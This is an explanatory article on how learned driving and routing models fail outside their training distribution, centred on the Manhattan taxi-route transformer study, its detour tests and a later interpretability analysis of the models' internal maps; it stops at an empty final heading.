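# Brittleness of learned driving and routing models outside their training distribution

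## How learned models drive and route, and what lies outside their training

A learned driving or routing model is a program that engineers fit to recorded examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Such models choose streets, forecast traffic or steer a car. They can work almost perfectly in conditions like those in the examples and still fail when a road closes or traffic changes, a weakness called brittleness.

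Conventional route planners and learned models handle a closed street differently. A conventional planner stores the city as a graph, with junctions as points and street segments as links, each with a travel time. It searches the graph for the path with the shortest total time. When a street closes, an operator deletes its link and the program searches again. The new route will be connected and legal because the search can use only the remaining links. If nobody reports the closure, the route still runs through the closed street. A model trained only on past trips, such as the language model that researchers built from Manhattan taxi rides, has no link to delete. It produces each turn from the turns before it, following patterns in the trip records. Anything it has learned about the street network is in its numerical weights, and researchers can find out only by testing whether that is enough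 to get around the closure.

### The parts of a driving system

Routing means choosing the sequence of streets from an origin to a destination, and it is a small part of driving. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe the classical design as a pipeline. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data, and a localization step works out where the car is on a map. Perception then detects and classifies objects and finds the drivable surface. A motion predictor forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds, and a planner chooses the car's own path and speed. Finally, a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. The planner usually receives the route from outside, as a sequence of lanes to follow or a command to turn left.

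Perception and motion prediction are the parts most often learned, since nobody can write rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Planning has changed the most. It long relied on hand-written rules and hand-tuned cost functions, but many newer planners start with imitation learning, in which engineers train the planner to copy recorded drivers. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the planner trains on rare situations, often simulated ones, and is rewarded for safety margins and smoothness. Routing and low-level control mostly remain conventional.

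Engineers build and tune each of these parts separately in a modular system, but train the whole chain jointly for the final driving task in an end-to-end system. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded. It once meant a network that turned camera images directly into steering. Many current end-to-end systems still produce recognisable intermediate outputs, such as a top-down picture of occupied space, but joint training shapes those outputs to serve the plan. Joint training reduces the information lost between modules but makes faults harder to locate.

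Experts disagree about which design copes better with rare events. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that rule-based systems are more brittle because engineers cannot write a rule for every odd situation, while models trained on enough fleet data respond sensibly to construction zones and emergency vehicles without explicit programming. They acknowledge that the operational evidence is early. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, disagrees. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that even the largest models still hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). He has a commercial interest in this argument, since Waymo's competitors sell the design he was criticising, but it does explain how Waymo builds its own cars.

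Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a vision-language model interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do, produces maps and generates paths for the car. Engineers can train all these parts together, but the system still outputs explicit objects and road elements that other software can check. A separate layer then tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes that layer as AI-based too.

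Waymo's product is an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that together do the whole driving task within set limits, without a human driver. Those limits make up its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. The ODD can differ from the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of situations in the data from which a model learned. For example, a freeway with a lane closed for night work can lie well inside the ODD but be almost absent from the data.

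### Distribution shift

A model is trained on situations from a distribution P and used on situations from a distribution Q. Training lowers the model's average loss, or penalty for wrong outputs, under P. When Q differs from P, which is called distribution shift, a low average loss under P does not generally guarantee a low one under Q.

Suppose that flooded lanes make up one in 10,000 training situations and the model mishandles every one of them. Those failures add 0.01 percentage points to its average error rate, which nobody would notice. During a week of storms, flooded lanes might become one situation in ten, and they alone would then produce an error rate of 10%. If no situation is more than k times as common under the deployment distribution Q as under the training distribution P, the average loss can grow at most k-fold. Here k is 1,000, so the bound is weak. An input that is rare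 or absent in the training distribution is called out-of-distribution. If an input that occurs under Q is wholly absent from P, no finite k exists, and the training loss gives no upper bound on the average loss under Q.

The right answer can change even when the model's input does not. A route model that receives only an origin and a destination gets the same input on the day a bridge closes as on the day before, although the correct route has changed.

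Several kinds of change can take a driving model outside its training distribution, and they call for different remedies. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, separate some of them experimentally by building pairs of routes in the CARLA driving simulator. The two routes in each pair share a location and traffic setup and differ only in one deliberate alteration. Some pairs change how things look. For example, an animal crosses where the training scenarios had a pedestrian, and the car should still brake. Others change the layout, as when a vehicle parked at an odd angle requires a different path around it. Others change how road users behave, as when pedestrians walk along the carriageway and the car has to stay slowly behind them.

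Some of the *Fail2Drive* alterations, such as a construction cone in the next lane, should not change how a planner drives. A planner that changes lanes anyway has probably learned to associate cones with lane changes because the two occurred together in its training data. This is shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but is not the reason for it.

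The last source of shift is the planner's own movement, which can cause a shift even when nothing in the world has changed. If a planner drifts half a metre to the left, its cameras show a view that careful human drivers hardly ever recorded. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) defines this mismatch as a difference between the expert's and the learner's distributions of states, where a state is the complete situation at one moment.

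Learned planners do not always fail on unfamiliar input. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) trained a planner only on simulated city streets and roundabouts in Parma, at an average speed of about 23 km/h, and report that it also drove reliably on multi-lane highways. They attribute this partly to its input, a top-down drawing of the road and vehicles. That seems plausible, but it also limits the result, because the simulator has no cameras or sensor noise and so appearance could not change. The unfamiliar test set also contained only ten scenarios.

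### How small errors compound

Distribution shift caused by a planner's own errors has a mathematical theory. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) starts from the fact that a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each state, influences which states come next. A car that steers itself therefore breaks standard learning theory's assumption that training and test examples come independently from one fixed distribution.

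Take a trip of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. On the states that the expert visits, the learned policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε. If errors had no after-effects, the expected extra cost would be at most Tε. But an error can put the car in a state the expert never reached, where ε no longer describes the policy, and in the worst case every later decision is wrong as well. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out the sum. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils the T − t + 1 decisions from there to the end, so the expected extra cost is

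Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1), for t = 1 to T.

Each of the T terms is at most εT, so the total is at most T²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general form as J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε, where J(π) and J(π\*) are the expected total costs of the learned policy and the expert.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, Tε is 0.1, or one bad decision in ten trips, and T²ε is 10, or ten bad decisions per trip. The sum is about 4.9, because the first error falls on average near the middle of the trip, leaving only half the decisions to go wrong. About 90% of trips contain no error, and in the rest about half the decisions are bad. If the trip doubles to 200 decisions, the sum rises to 18.8, nearly four times as much. The Parma planner makes 20 decisions a second, so it makes 100 in five seconds.

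The bound is a worst case. Some constructed problems reach it, as Ross and colleagues note, but a real car that drifts towards the edge of its lane can usually steer back. Ross and colleagues represent how recoverable mistakes are with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, or 0.5 in the example above if u = 5. But ε must now be the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches, and recordings of the expert contain few of those. Their algorithm, DAgger, collects the missing data by letting the learned policy drive, asking the expert for the right action in each state it reaches, and retraining on all the data gathered so far.

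Later work has found both better and worse bounds. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that error from plain copying can grow only linearly with the length of the task, even without an expert to consult during training. This result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, a model class able to represent that expert, one policy for all time steps, and training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving the expert's action a low probability. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such results rely on measures of error suited to discrete choices. Steering angles are continuous, and under these measures a copy that is off by a hundredth of a degree counts as wrong. Measuring error by distance instead, they prove that it can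 grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that damp out small disturbances, if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. Policies that commit to several actions at once can avoid this growth, as can training on more widely spread demonstrations. The proof uses specially constructed systems, so it does not show how often cars behave this way.

These results all assume that the roads and traffic are the same as in training, so ε is unknown once a street closes.

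Because errors compound, open-loop tests can miss failures that closed-loop tests reveal. An open-loop test gives the model recorded situations and compares its output with what the recorded driver did. Each new frame returns the model to that driver's path, so errors never accumulate. Guan and colleagues add that a planner can score well in open-loop tests by extrapolating the car's current motion while making little use of the camera images. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it meets next, but when the test is run in simulation, the sensors and other drivers only approximate real ones. Some benchmarks fall in between, such as NAVSIM, which scores plans against real sensor logs but does not let the surrounding traffic react.

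### Attributing failures on the road

A robotaxi's failure in an unusual situation does not by itself prove that a brittle learned model caused it. Deployed systems mix learned and hand-written parts, rules also fail in situations their programmers did not foresee, and public filings seldom identify the part at fault.

One Waymo recall shows that it can be hard to tell whether a learned model caused a failure. The recall concerns cars that drove into freeway construction zones. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle regulator, Waymo named its entire "5th Generation ADS" (automated driving system) as the component. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter (2026) lists 3,871 units and classes the component as self-driving software. The recall notice, as quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis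 after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, attributes the behaviour to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. Wrong priorities would point to a planning fault and failure to recognise the zone to a perception fault, but either fault could be in a trained network or in hand-written code.

A car can also detect a hazard and still respond inadequately. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars may detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. In such cases perception has worked at least partly, and the weak response might come from a learned planner or from a threshold set by an engineer. For the cars that passed stopped school buses, the component entry in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* gives only a range of software versions,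 from the release of 20 August 2025 up to but not including that of 5 November. A release can contain both retrained models and edited rules, so the range does not show whether a learned model was at fault. The clearest exception is an earlier recall, listed in Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), over inaccurate predictions of how a towed vehicle would move. That description identifies the function as motion prediction, which developers usually build by learning.

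Researchers with access to a model's internal outputs can identify which part of it failed. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested TransFuser++, a learned driving model that reports the objects it detects as well as its intended path. On a blocked road, it correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to continue at full speed, so the fault was in its learned planning, not its perception. Locating a fault in a robotaxi this way would require the car's internal logs and knowledge of which parts its makers had trained.

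## A taxi-route model forced off its route

The cause of a failure is much easier to identify when one learned model does the whole task and researchers know both its training data and the right answers. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) created such a case in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* by training transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models, to give directions in Manhattan. Their system has no cameras, traffic or hand-written rules, so any wrong turn comes from the trained network.

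### The streets and the training routes

The study's map of Manhattan is a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each segment has a length and one of eight compass directions. No intersection has two exits in the same direction, so a starting point and a list such as "north, north, east" determine a single path. A typical intersection has two legal exits. Some turns are legal only for drivers approaching from one side. The graph represents these restrictions by splitting the real crossing into several intersections.

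Origins and destinations came from New York taxi records for January to March 2014. About 3.4 million rides remained after the researchers removed duplicates and trips outside Manhattan. These records give only the pick-up and drop-off points, so the researchers had to use algorithms to compute the streets in between, and the models learned from those computed routes rather than the ones taxi drivers took.

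Vafa and colleagues generated routes in three ways. For the shortest-path set, they ran Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard search for the shortest path through a graph, on each pair of points and obtained 2.9 million routes. For the noisy shortest-path set, they imitated traffic by adding a random amount to the length of every street, averaging the street's own length, before running the search. They repeated this with fifty random draws and obtained 31 million routes. The random-walk set has 91 million routes and does not use the taxi trips. Each walk starts at a random intersection and takes random legal turns until it reaches a randomly drawn length between 3 and 100, and its stopping point becomes its destination.

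The researchers converted each route into a sequence of tokens, the units a language model processes. Each sequence contains the origin, the destination, one direction for every street segment and an end marker. (A "turn" below means any of these directions, including straight on.) The three training sets contain 120 million, 1.7 billion and 4.7 billion tokens. The researchers trained networks of two sizes, with 89.3 million and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), from scratch to predict the next token. Both follow the design of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. For each training set, the researchers analysed the size that did better on held-out routes, which was the small network for shortest paths and the large one for the other two.

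The models did very well in ordinary use. The researchers gave each model pairs of origins and destinations that were not in its training set, and had it build a route by always taking its most probable next turn. Between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid, meaning that every turn was legal and the route ended at the destination. The shortest-path model found the shortest route 97% of the time. For the noisy model, 94% of routes were the shortest under one of the noisy sets of street lengths.

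### Why next-turn accuracy misleads

Earlier studies of models trained on board games relied on two checks, and Vafa and colleagues applied both. The next-turn test checks whether the model's most probable next turn is legal, given the beginning of a test route. All three models score 100% after rounding, though none is perfect. The other check trains a linear classifier, known as a probe, to predict the current intersection from the network's internal activity. The probe is correct 91% of the time for the shortest-path model, 92% for the noisy model and 99% for the random-walk model.

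The next-turn test is open-loop because every beginning comes from a correctly computed route, not from the model's own turns. Better-chosen beginnings would not fix the test's other weakness, which is that a model can output legal moves without tracking its position.

Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop disks into a grid of seven columns, each with room for n disks, until the grid is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 encodes nothing about the board. But if n is 1,000, more than 99% of possible boards have no full column, so every move on them is legal and the model scores above 99% on next-move legality. A test that follows the game until columns fill up would reveal the model's failure.

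Many Manhattan corners also resemble one another. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports only 104 different sets of legal exits across 4,516 intersections. A model that confuses two corners with the same exits will still predict a legal turn, and the mistake may not show until several turns later. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has the complete map if its next-turn predictions are exactly right after every possible beginning, but Connect-4 shows that predictions that are nearly always right don't guarantee this.

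### Compression and distinction

Their alternative compares whole continuations of a route, not single turns. They treat the city as a finite automaton, a system with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the taxi task, a state q is a current intersection paired with a destination, which gives about 21 million states. Let L(q) be the set of all legal continuations from q. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. Let A(s) be the set of continuations the model accepts after a route begins with the turns s. The model has recovered the map if A(s) = L(q) for every state q and every beginning s that leads to q.

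By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states of the smallest automaton for a task, at least one continuation is valid from one state but not from the other. A model can therefore err by treating one state as two or by failing to tell two states apart.

Sequence compression tests for the first error. Suppose two taxi rides on a regular grid start at the same corner and have the same destination. One goes north and then east, the other east and then north, so both reach the same new corner and have the same legal ways to continue. If the model then gives "north" a probability of 30% after the first ride but only 0.4% after the second, it accepts the move in one case and rejects it in the other, and therefore fails on this pair.

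To run the test, the researchers pick a state at random and build two different beginnings of equal length that lead to it. They have the model generate 30 complete continuations after one beginning and check whether it also accepts them after the other. The pair scores 0 if the model rejects any continuation and 1 otherwise. Thirty samples can miss a discrepancy, so the average score is an upper limit on the model's consistency.

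Sequence distinction tests for the second error. Imagine two corners, C and D, from which a taxi can drive two blocks north. After those two blocks a street leads west from the route that began at C, but none leads west from the route that began at D. "North, north, west" is then legal from C and illegal from D, while "north" and "north, north" are legal from both. The boundary between the two states is the set of all such shortest separating continuations. If B is the true boundary between states q₁ and q₂, B′ is the boundary implied by the model's probabilities, and s₁ and s₂ are routes leading to the two states, then

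recall = |B ∩ (A(s₁) \ A(s₂))| / |B|

precision = |B′ ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |B′|

The vertical bars give the size of a set, and the backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The uniform guesser in Connect-4 has a recall of 0 because it treats all boards alike. For Manhattan, the researchers averaged over 1,000 pairs of states and used five-turn continuations to find the true boundary.

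The scores on all the tests, as fractions of 1, were:

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
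| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model almost always distinguishes different states, but half the time it treats the same state inconsistently. When Vafa and colleagues limited the compression test to continuations one turn long, this model scored 100%, so its inconsistencies appear only in longer continuations. The other two models do badly on everything except the older checks.

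Some of these low scores are not evidence that a model lacks a map. A perfect planner that proposes only shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, and the recall formula would count this as a failure to accept a legal continuation. Some of the recall gap between the shortest-path and random-walk models must therefore come from what each learned to propose. Compression is a fairer test of the shortest-path model, because a perfect planner would propose the same routes from the same corner however the taxi got there.

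The exact figure of 0.50 also depends on the 1% threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the random-walk model's compression score is only 0.16. With a threshold of one in a million, it reaches 0.99, but distinction recall falls to 0.11, because a model that accepts nearly everything is consistent without telling places apart. The researchers' conclusion does not depend on the choice of 1%, since no threshold they tried gave the model high scores on all three measures.

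The researchers also tried to draw the map that each model's routes imply. They generated 6,400 routes between randomly chosen intersections and fitted streets to them, using real streets wherever a turn was legal and inventing one only where it was not. The resulting maps contain streets labelled northwest that run east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the rate the random-walk model produced invalid ones. The map from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's errors do not look random. Beckmann and colleagues dispute that such maps reveal what the network has stored.

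The models also did worse under distribution shift in this exercise when nothing interfered with their routes. The random pairs of intersections were distributed differently from the training pairs, and the share of valid routes fell from above 95% to 75% for the shortest-path model, 65% for the noisy model and 80% for the random-walk model.

### The detour test

To see whether these faults matter in use, Vafa and colleagues forced the models off their chosen routes. They gave each model an origin and a destination from the test set and had it build a route turn by turn. At each turn, with probability p, they replaced the model's choice with another turn that is legal on the real map. For random detours, they picked the replacement at random from the legal turns. For adversarial detours, they used the legal turn the model considered least likely, which, according to Beckmann and colleagues,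 almost always points away from the destination. The model then had to continue from its new position, with the replacement turn as part of its input.

The researchers never force a turn that would make the task impossible. After each one there is still a legal path to the destination within the limit of 100 steps, and once the remaining steps only just suffice, the forcing stops. A program with the true map therefore scores 100% at every value of p. The percentages of valid routes were:

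| Forced turn | Training routes | p = 0% | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

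The published standard errors, up to 5 percentage points, are consistent with about 100 rides per setting. Small differences, such as the noisy model's 52% under random detours and 64% under adversarial ones, could therefore easily be due to chance. The collapse between 0% and 10% is far too large to be explained by chance.

The 1% detour probability applies to every turn, so about 32% of rides include at least one forced turn. This is a rough estimate that is not in the paper. The shortest-path set has 120.4 million tokens in 2.93 million routes, or about 41 tokens per route. Three of those are the origin, the destination and the end marker, which leaves about 38 turns. The chance that a ride of 38 turns has no forced turn is 0.99³⁸, or 68%. The share of invalid routes was close to the estimated 32%, at 31% with random detours and 34% with adversarial ones, so a single forced turn usually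 causes the shortest-path model to produce an invalid route.

The noisy model fits the same pattern. Its routes average about 52 turns, so about 41% of its rides would include a forced turn at p = 1%, and 48% and 36% of its rides failed. The estimate is approximate because rides differ in length and no turn can be forced at corners with only one legal exit. The random replacement may also match the turn the model had chosen. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), a later paper, rules that out in its own version of the test by defining the inserted turn as a legal one other than the model's first choice. A few rides do seem to recover from forced turns. At p = 10%, only about 2% of 38-turn rides would have none, yet 8% and 6% of the shortest-path model's routes were valid.

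### No street was closed

Press accounts describe a different experiment, in which streets were closed. According to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), the researchers "closed some streets and added detours". Keyon Vafa, the lead author, told MIT that performance fell from nearly 100% to 67% "if we close just 1 percent of the possible streets". PC Gamer's *New MIT study shows what you already knew about AI* and Live Science's *Large language models not fit for real world use scientists warn* repeat his remark. The 67% is close to the shortest-path model's 69% and 66% at p = 1%, but in the published procedure p is the chance of an override at each turn, and all 9,846 street segments stay open. The MIT article also reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail, but the random-walk model stayed at 99% or 100% with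 up to 10% of turns forced.

Closing 1% of the segments would remove about 98 of them, and a model without data on the closures could fail for lack of information, as a conventional planner with an outdated map would. The detour test leaves the city unchanged and withholds no information. The model receives every forced turn as input and must work out where the taxi now is and continue legally. The test therefore isolates a fault that a conventional planner with the same map would not have, but it does not measure how the models would perform if a street were closed.

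The test resembles what happens when a driver meets a barrier, takes another street and needs new directions. The 1% setting is the most realistic, with at most one forced turn on most rides. No real driver is overruled at three turns out of four. Unlike the model in the test, a navigation product could discard the history and start a new request from the current corner, so that the input would again look like an ordinary trip. This might let many rides reach their destinations, provided that the new pair of origin and destination resembled those in training.

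### What the random walks add

The training routes explain much of the contrast in the detour results. Every route in the shortest-path set is the shortest one for its origin and destination, so the set has no example of a taxi that goes the wrong way and then reaches its destination. Once a forced turn takes the taxi off the shortest path, the sequence so far is strictly out-of-distribution, and it could not have occurred in the set however many more taxi trips the researchers had added. The streets themselves are well covered, since the 2.9 million routes contain about 112 million turns, or roughly 11,000 for each street segment on average, although quiet streets must receive far fewer.

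Random walks contain many such examples. A walk may head away from its eventual destination, circle a block, or pass the destination and come back. Each turn is chosen at random from the legal ones, so any legal turn can occur at any corner, after many different beginnings. A single forced turn is therefore much like the turns in the random-walk model's training data. If the model's rides are about as long as its training routes, which average 49 turns, nearly all of them include a forced turn at p = 10%, yet its routes remained valid. Like DAgger, random walks add situations away from the expert's path, but without consulting an expert.

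More data of the same kind does not have this effect. The noisy set has about ten times as many routes as the shortest-path set, but each is still an efficient way to the destination under some assumed traffic, and the noisy model did no better with detours. The amount of training does not explain the difference either. Vafa and colleagues trained the noisy and random-walk models at the same size, with five passes over the noisy set for a total of about 8.4 billion tokens and one pass over the random-walk set for 4.7 billion. The random-walk set, however, had three times as many distinct routes, and they were far more varied.

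Vafa and colleagues also tested two transformers that other researchers had trained to predict Othello moves, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games. They replaced some of the models' moves with other legal ones. The championship model completed 66% of games legally when 1% of moves were replaced at random, but only 5% when 10% were replaced. The synthetic-game model completed at least 96% legally in every setting, including when half of all moves were replaced adversarially. Its compression score was 0.98, compared with 0.00 for the championship model. In the MIT article, Vafa attributes the difference to random play, which shows the full range of possible moves, including bad ones that champions would avoid.

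The comparison between the taxi models is less even than it appears in the table. Beckmann and colleagues found that a random-walk training ride typically starts only 9 moves from its destination, because a walk tends to double back on itself. If the random-walk model's test pairs came from the same kind of walk, its destinations were much closer than those of the shortest-path model, and it had far more spare steps to recover. The scoring also ignores efficiency. Beckmann and colleagues report that the random-walk model imitates the wandering of its training routes and often overshoots the destination before looping back, and the detour test counts such a route as valid if it arrives within the limit. Only one of the three training sets contains wrong turns, and all of its routes wander, so the results don't show whether a model could learn to recover from wrong turns and still give short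 routes.

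## Why the taxi model fails, and whether other models do too

Vafa and colleagues attribute the detour failures to incoherent internal maps of Manhattan. Their evidence is the compression and distinction scores and the impossible street maps they reconstructed from the models' routes. How strongly the reconstructed maps support this explanation depends on how the researchers drew them.

When the reconstruction algorithm has to add a street, it ends the street at the nearby intersection from which it can follow the most remaining directions. An added street can be up to half a mile or a mile long, depending on the setting. Each intersection can have only one exit in each direction, and the algorithm drops routes it cannot fit within these limits.

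A model with a perfect map might still produce an impossible street by occasionally outputting the wrong direction. Vafa and colleagues drew a far better map from randomly corrupted routes than from the model's routes, which rules out isolated errors as the explanation, but a model can also lose track of its position on a correct map. After an isolated error, the remaining directions still fit the true route, so one short false street is often enough to accommodate it. A model that has lost track of its position keeps giving directions suited to some other corner, and the map-drawing algorithm has to add a street to a corner where they work, perhaps half a mile away. Enough of these errors could produce flyovers even if the stored map were perfect. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to distinguish a bad map from a lost position.

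### A map inside the network

For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the large random-walk model's internal activity over the training rides that passed through that intersection, then subtracted the overall average. The result, which they call the intersection's feature, is a direction in the model's 1,600-dimensional activity space.

They first tested whether they could read the taxi's position on new rides from these features. The reading was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections in the test. The probe in the original study had also read the random-walk model's position with 99% accuracy, but neither result shows that the model uses this information to choose its turns.

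The teleportation test checks whether the model uses the intersection features. Suppose a taxi is one block west of its destination, so the correct move is east. The researchers subtract the feature of its current corner and add that of a corner one block south of the destination, from which the correct move is north. If the model takes its position from the feature, it should now output "north". In the 200 scenes used to tune the edit, the model made the move that fitted the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% when the researchers used the features of random intersections. In the full test, the edit worked in more than half the scenes for 94.0% of 4,202 intersections, and at least once for 99.3%.

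The street-steering test checks whether the network also encodes where each street leads. The researchers insert one intersection's feature into a prompt, average out the rest of the prompt, feed in a legal move and see which feature grows most. The correct next intersection's feature grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. The researchers also trained probes to predict where each move would lead, and the probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections not used to train them.

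The evidence for streets is weaker than for intersections. A road map with one street in ten leading to the wrong corner would be poor, although the errors may come from the tests. The steering test is erratic. Late in the training of a smaller model, the top-five score on this test fell from 59.3% to 32.2% while street-probe accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. The evidence for legal exits is stronger, since the researchers recovered the exact set of exits from 99.4% of the intersection features.

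The network encodes the direction of the destination separately, in what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

### Losing track of position

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to crowding among the intersection features. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space of 1,600 dimensions, which can hold only 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions. The features are also concentrated in a small part of that space, with 244 dimensions containing 90% of their variation. They therefore overlap, which is known as superposition. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48°, so activating one feature partly activates others.

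The position signal at each step is how strongly the current intersection's feature is active. Activity along other intersection features interferes with this signal. When the signal is weak, the feature for a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model then favours moves that are legal at that intersection.

Most of these slips are harmless. Intersections with the same legal exits tend to have similar features, so the model's next move is usually legal at the true intersection too. The network also uses its record of recent positions and can recover its position a few moves later. In harmless slips, the position signal had a median strength of 360, in the units of the network's activity. The median was 244 in one group of slips that led to illegal moves, where the true and mistaken intersections shared about a third of their exits. It was 171 in the worst failures, where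 the two intersections typically shared no exits.

The signal weakens sharply in what Beckmann and colleagues call the "deep-and-far" regime, when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in rides like those in training are deep-and-far. The reconstructed maps, however, came from rides between intersections a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. When they generated new rides over similar distances, 5.4% of positions were deep-and-far, and 57.4% of the illegal moves occurred there. On this account, the stored map is sound, and distribution shift triggers the failures.

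Repeated detours have the same effect. A single forced turn does not weaken the signal noticeably more than one of the model's own turns, but many forced turns keep the taxi far from its destination late in the ride. This fits the original results, in which the random-walk model still performed well with overrides at 10% of turns but deteriorated at 75%.

Beckmann and colleagues ran their own detour test on 10,000 pairs of origins and destinations, with adversarial overrides at 75% of turns. The model stopped at its destination on 63.6% of rides, made an illegal move on 25.6% and stopped somewhere else on 10.7%. They used the original rule for choosing the forced turns, and got a similar 63.1% when they ran the original benchmark code. Vafa and colleagues reported 51%, with a standard error of 5 points, so sampling error may not explain the whole gap.

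Beckmann and colleagues tested their explanation by intervening on the signal. Clearing the interference just before an illegal move reduced the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. They also added the correct intersection's feature after every move. In the test with distant destinations, this raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. Detour success rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. A weak signal is therefore one cause of the detour failures, but strengthening it in this way left about three-quarters of them. The method is also impractical because it requires a second program that already tracks the taxi's location.

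Beckmann and colleagues also question what the compression score measures. In all 146 pairs of rides they examined that ended at the same intersection, the network's activity gave the correct intersection for both rides, even in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. In another experiment, they kept the rides fixed and moved the destination farther away, and the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The low scores therefore seem to come mostly from errors later in the continuation, not from a failure to recognise that two rides have reached the same place.

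### What each side establishes

Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Vafa and colleagues define whether a model has recovered the map by which continuations it accepts. The random-walk model fails by that standard regardless of what its network contains, and Beckmann and colleagues do not dispute that it behaves badly outside its training distribution. But they show that bad routes are not sufficient evidence of a bad stored map.

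Their defence of the random-walk model does not extend to the much more fragile models trained on shortest paths. In a briefer comparison, they could read the position reliably at only 12.7% of intersections for the shortest-path model and 17.1% for the noisy one. They recovered the exact set of legal exits at 18.1% and 22.3% of intersections, compared with 9.6% for always guessing the most common set. The two models completed 0.0% and 0.2% of the adversarial detour rides. A trained probe read the shortest-path model's position with 92.3% accuracy, but editing the activity along the probe's directions produced the intended next move only 20.5% of the time. For these models the original diagnosis still looks right, or at least nobody has found a good map inside them. Both have a working goal compass, which may help them on ordinary trips.

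The two diagnoses call for different remedies. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training the random-walk model on more deep-and-far rides, but have not tried this. The shortest-path models would first need data that let them learn the streets properly.

### Changing the training objective

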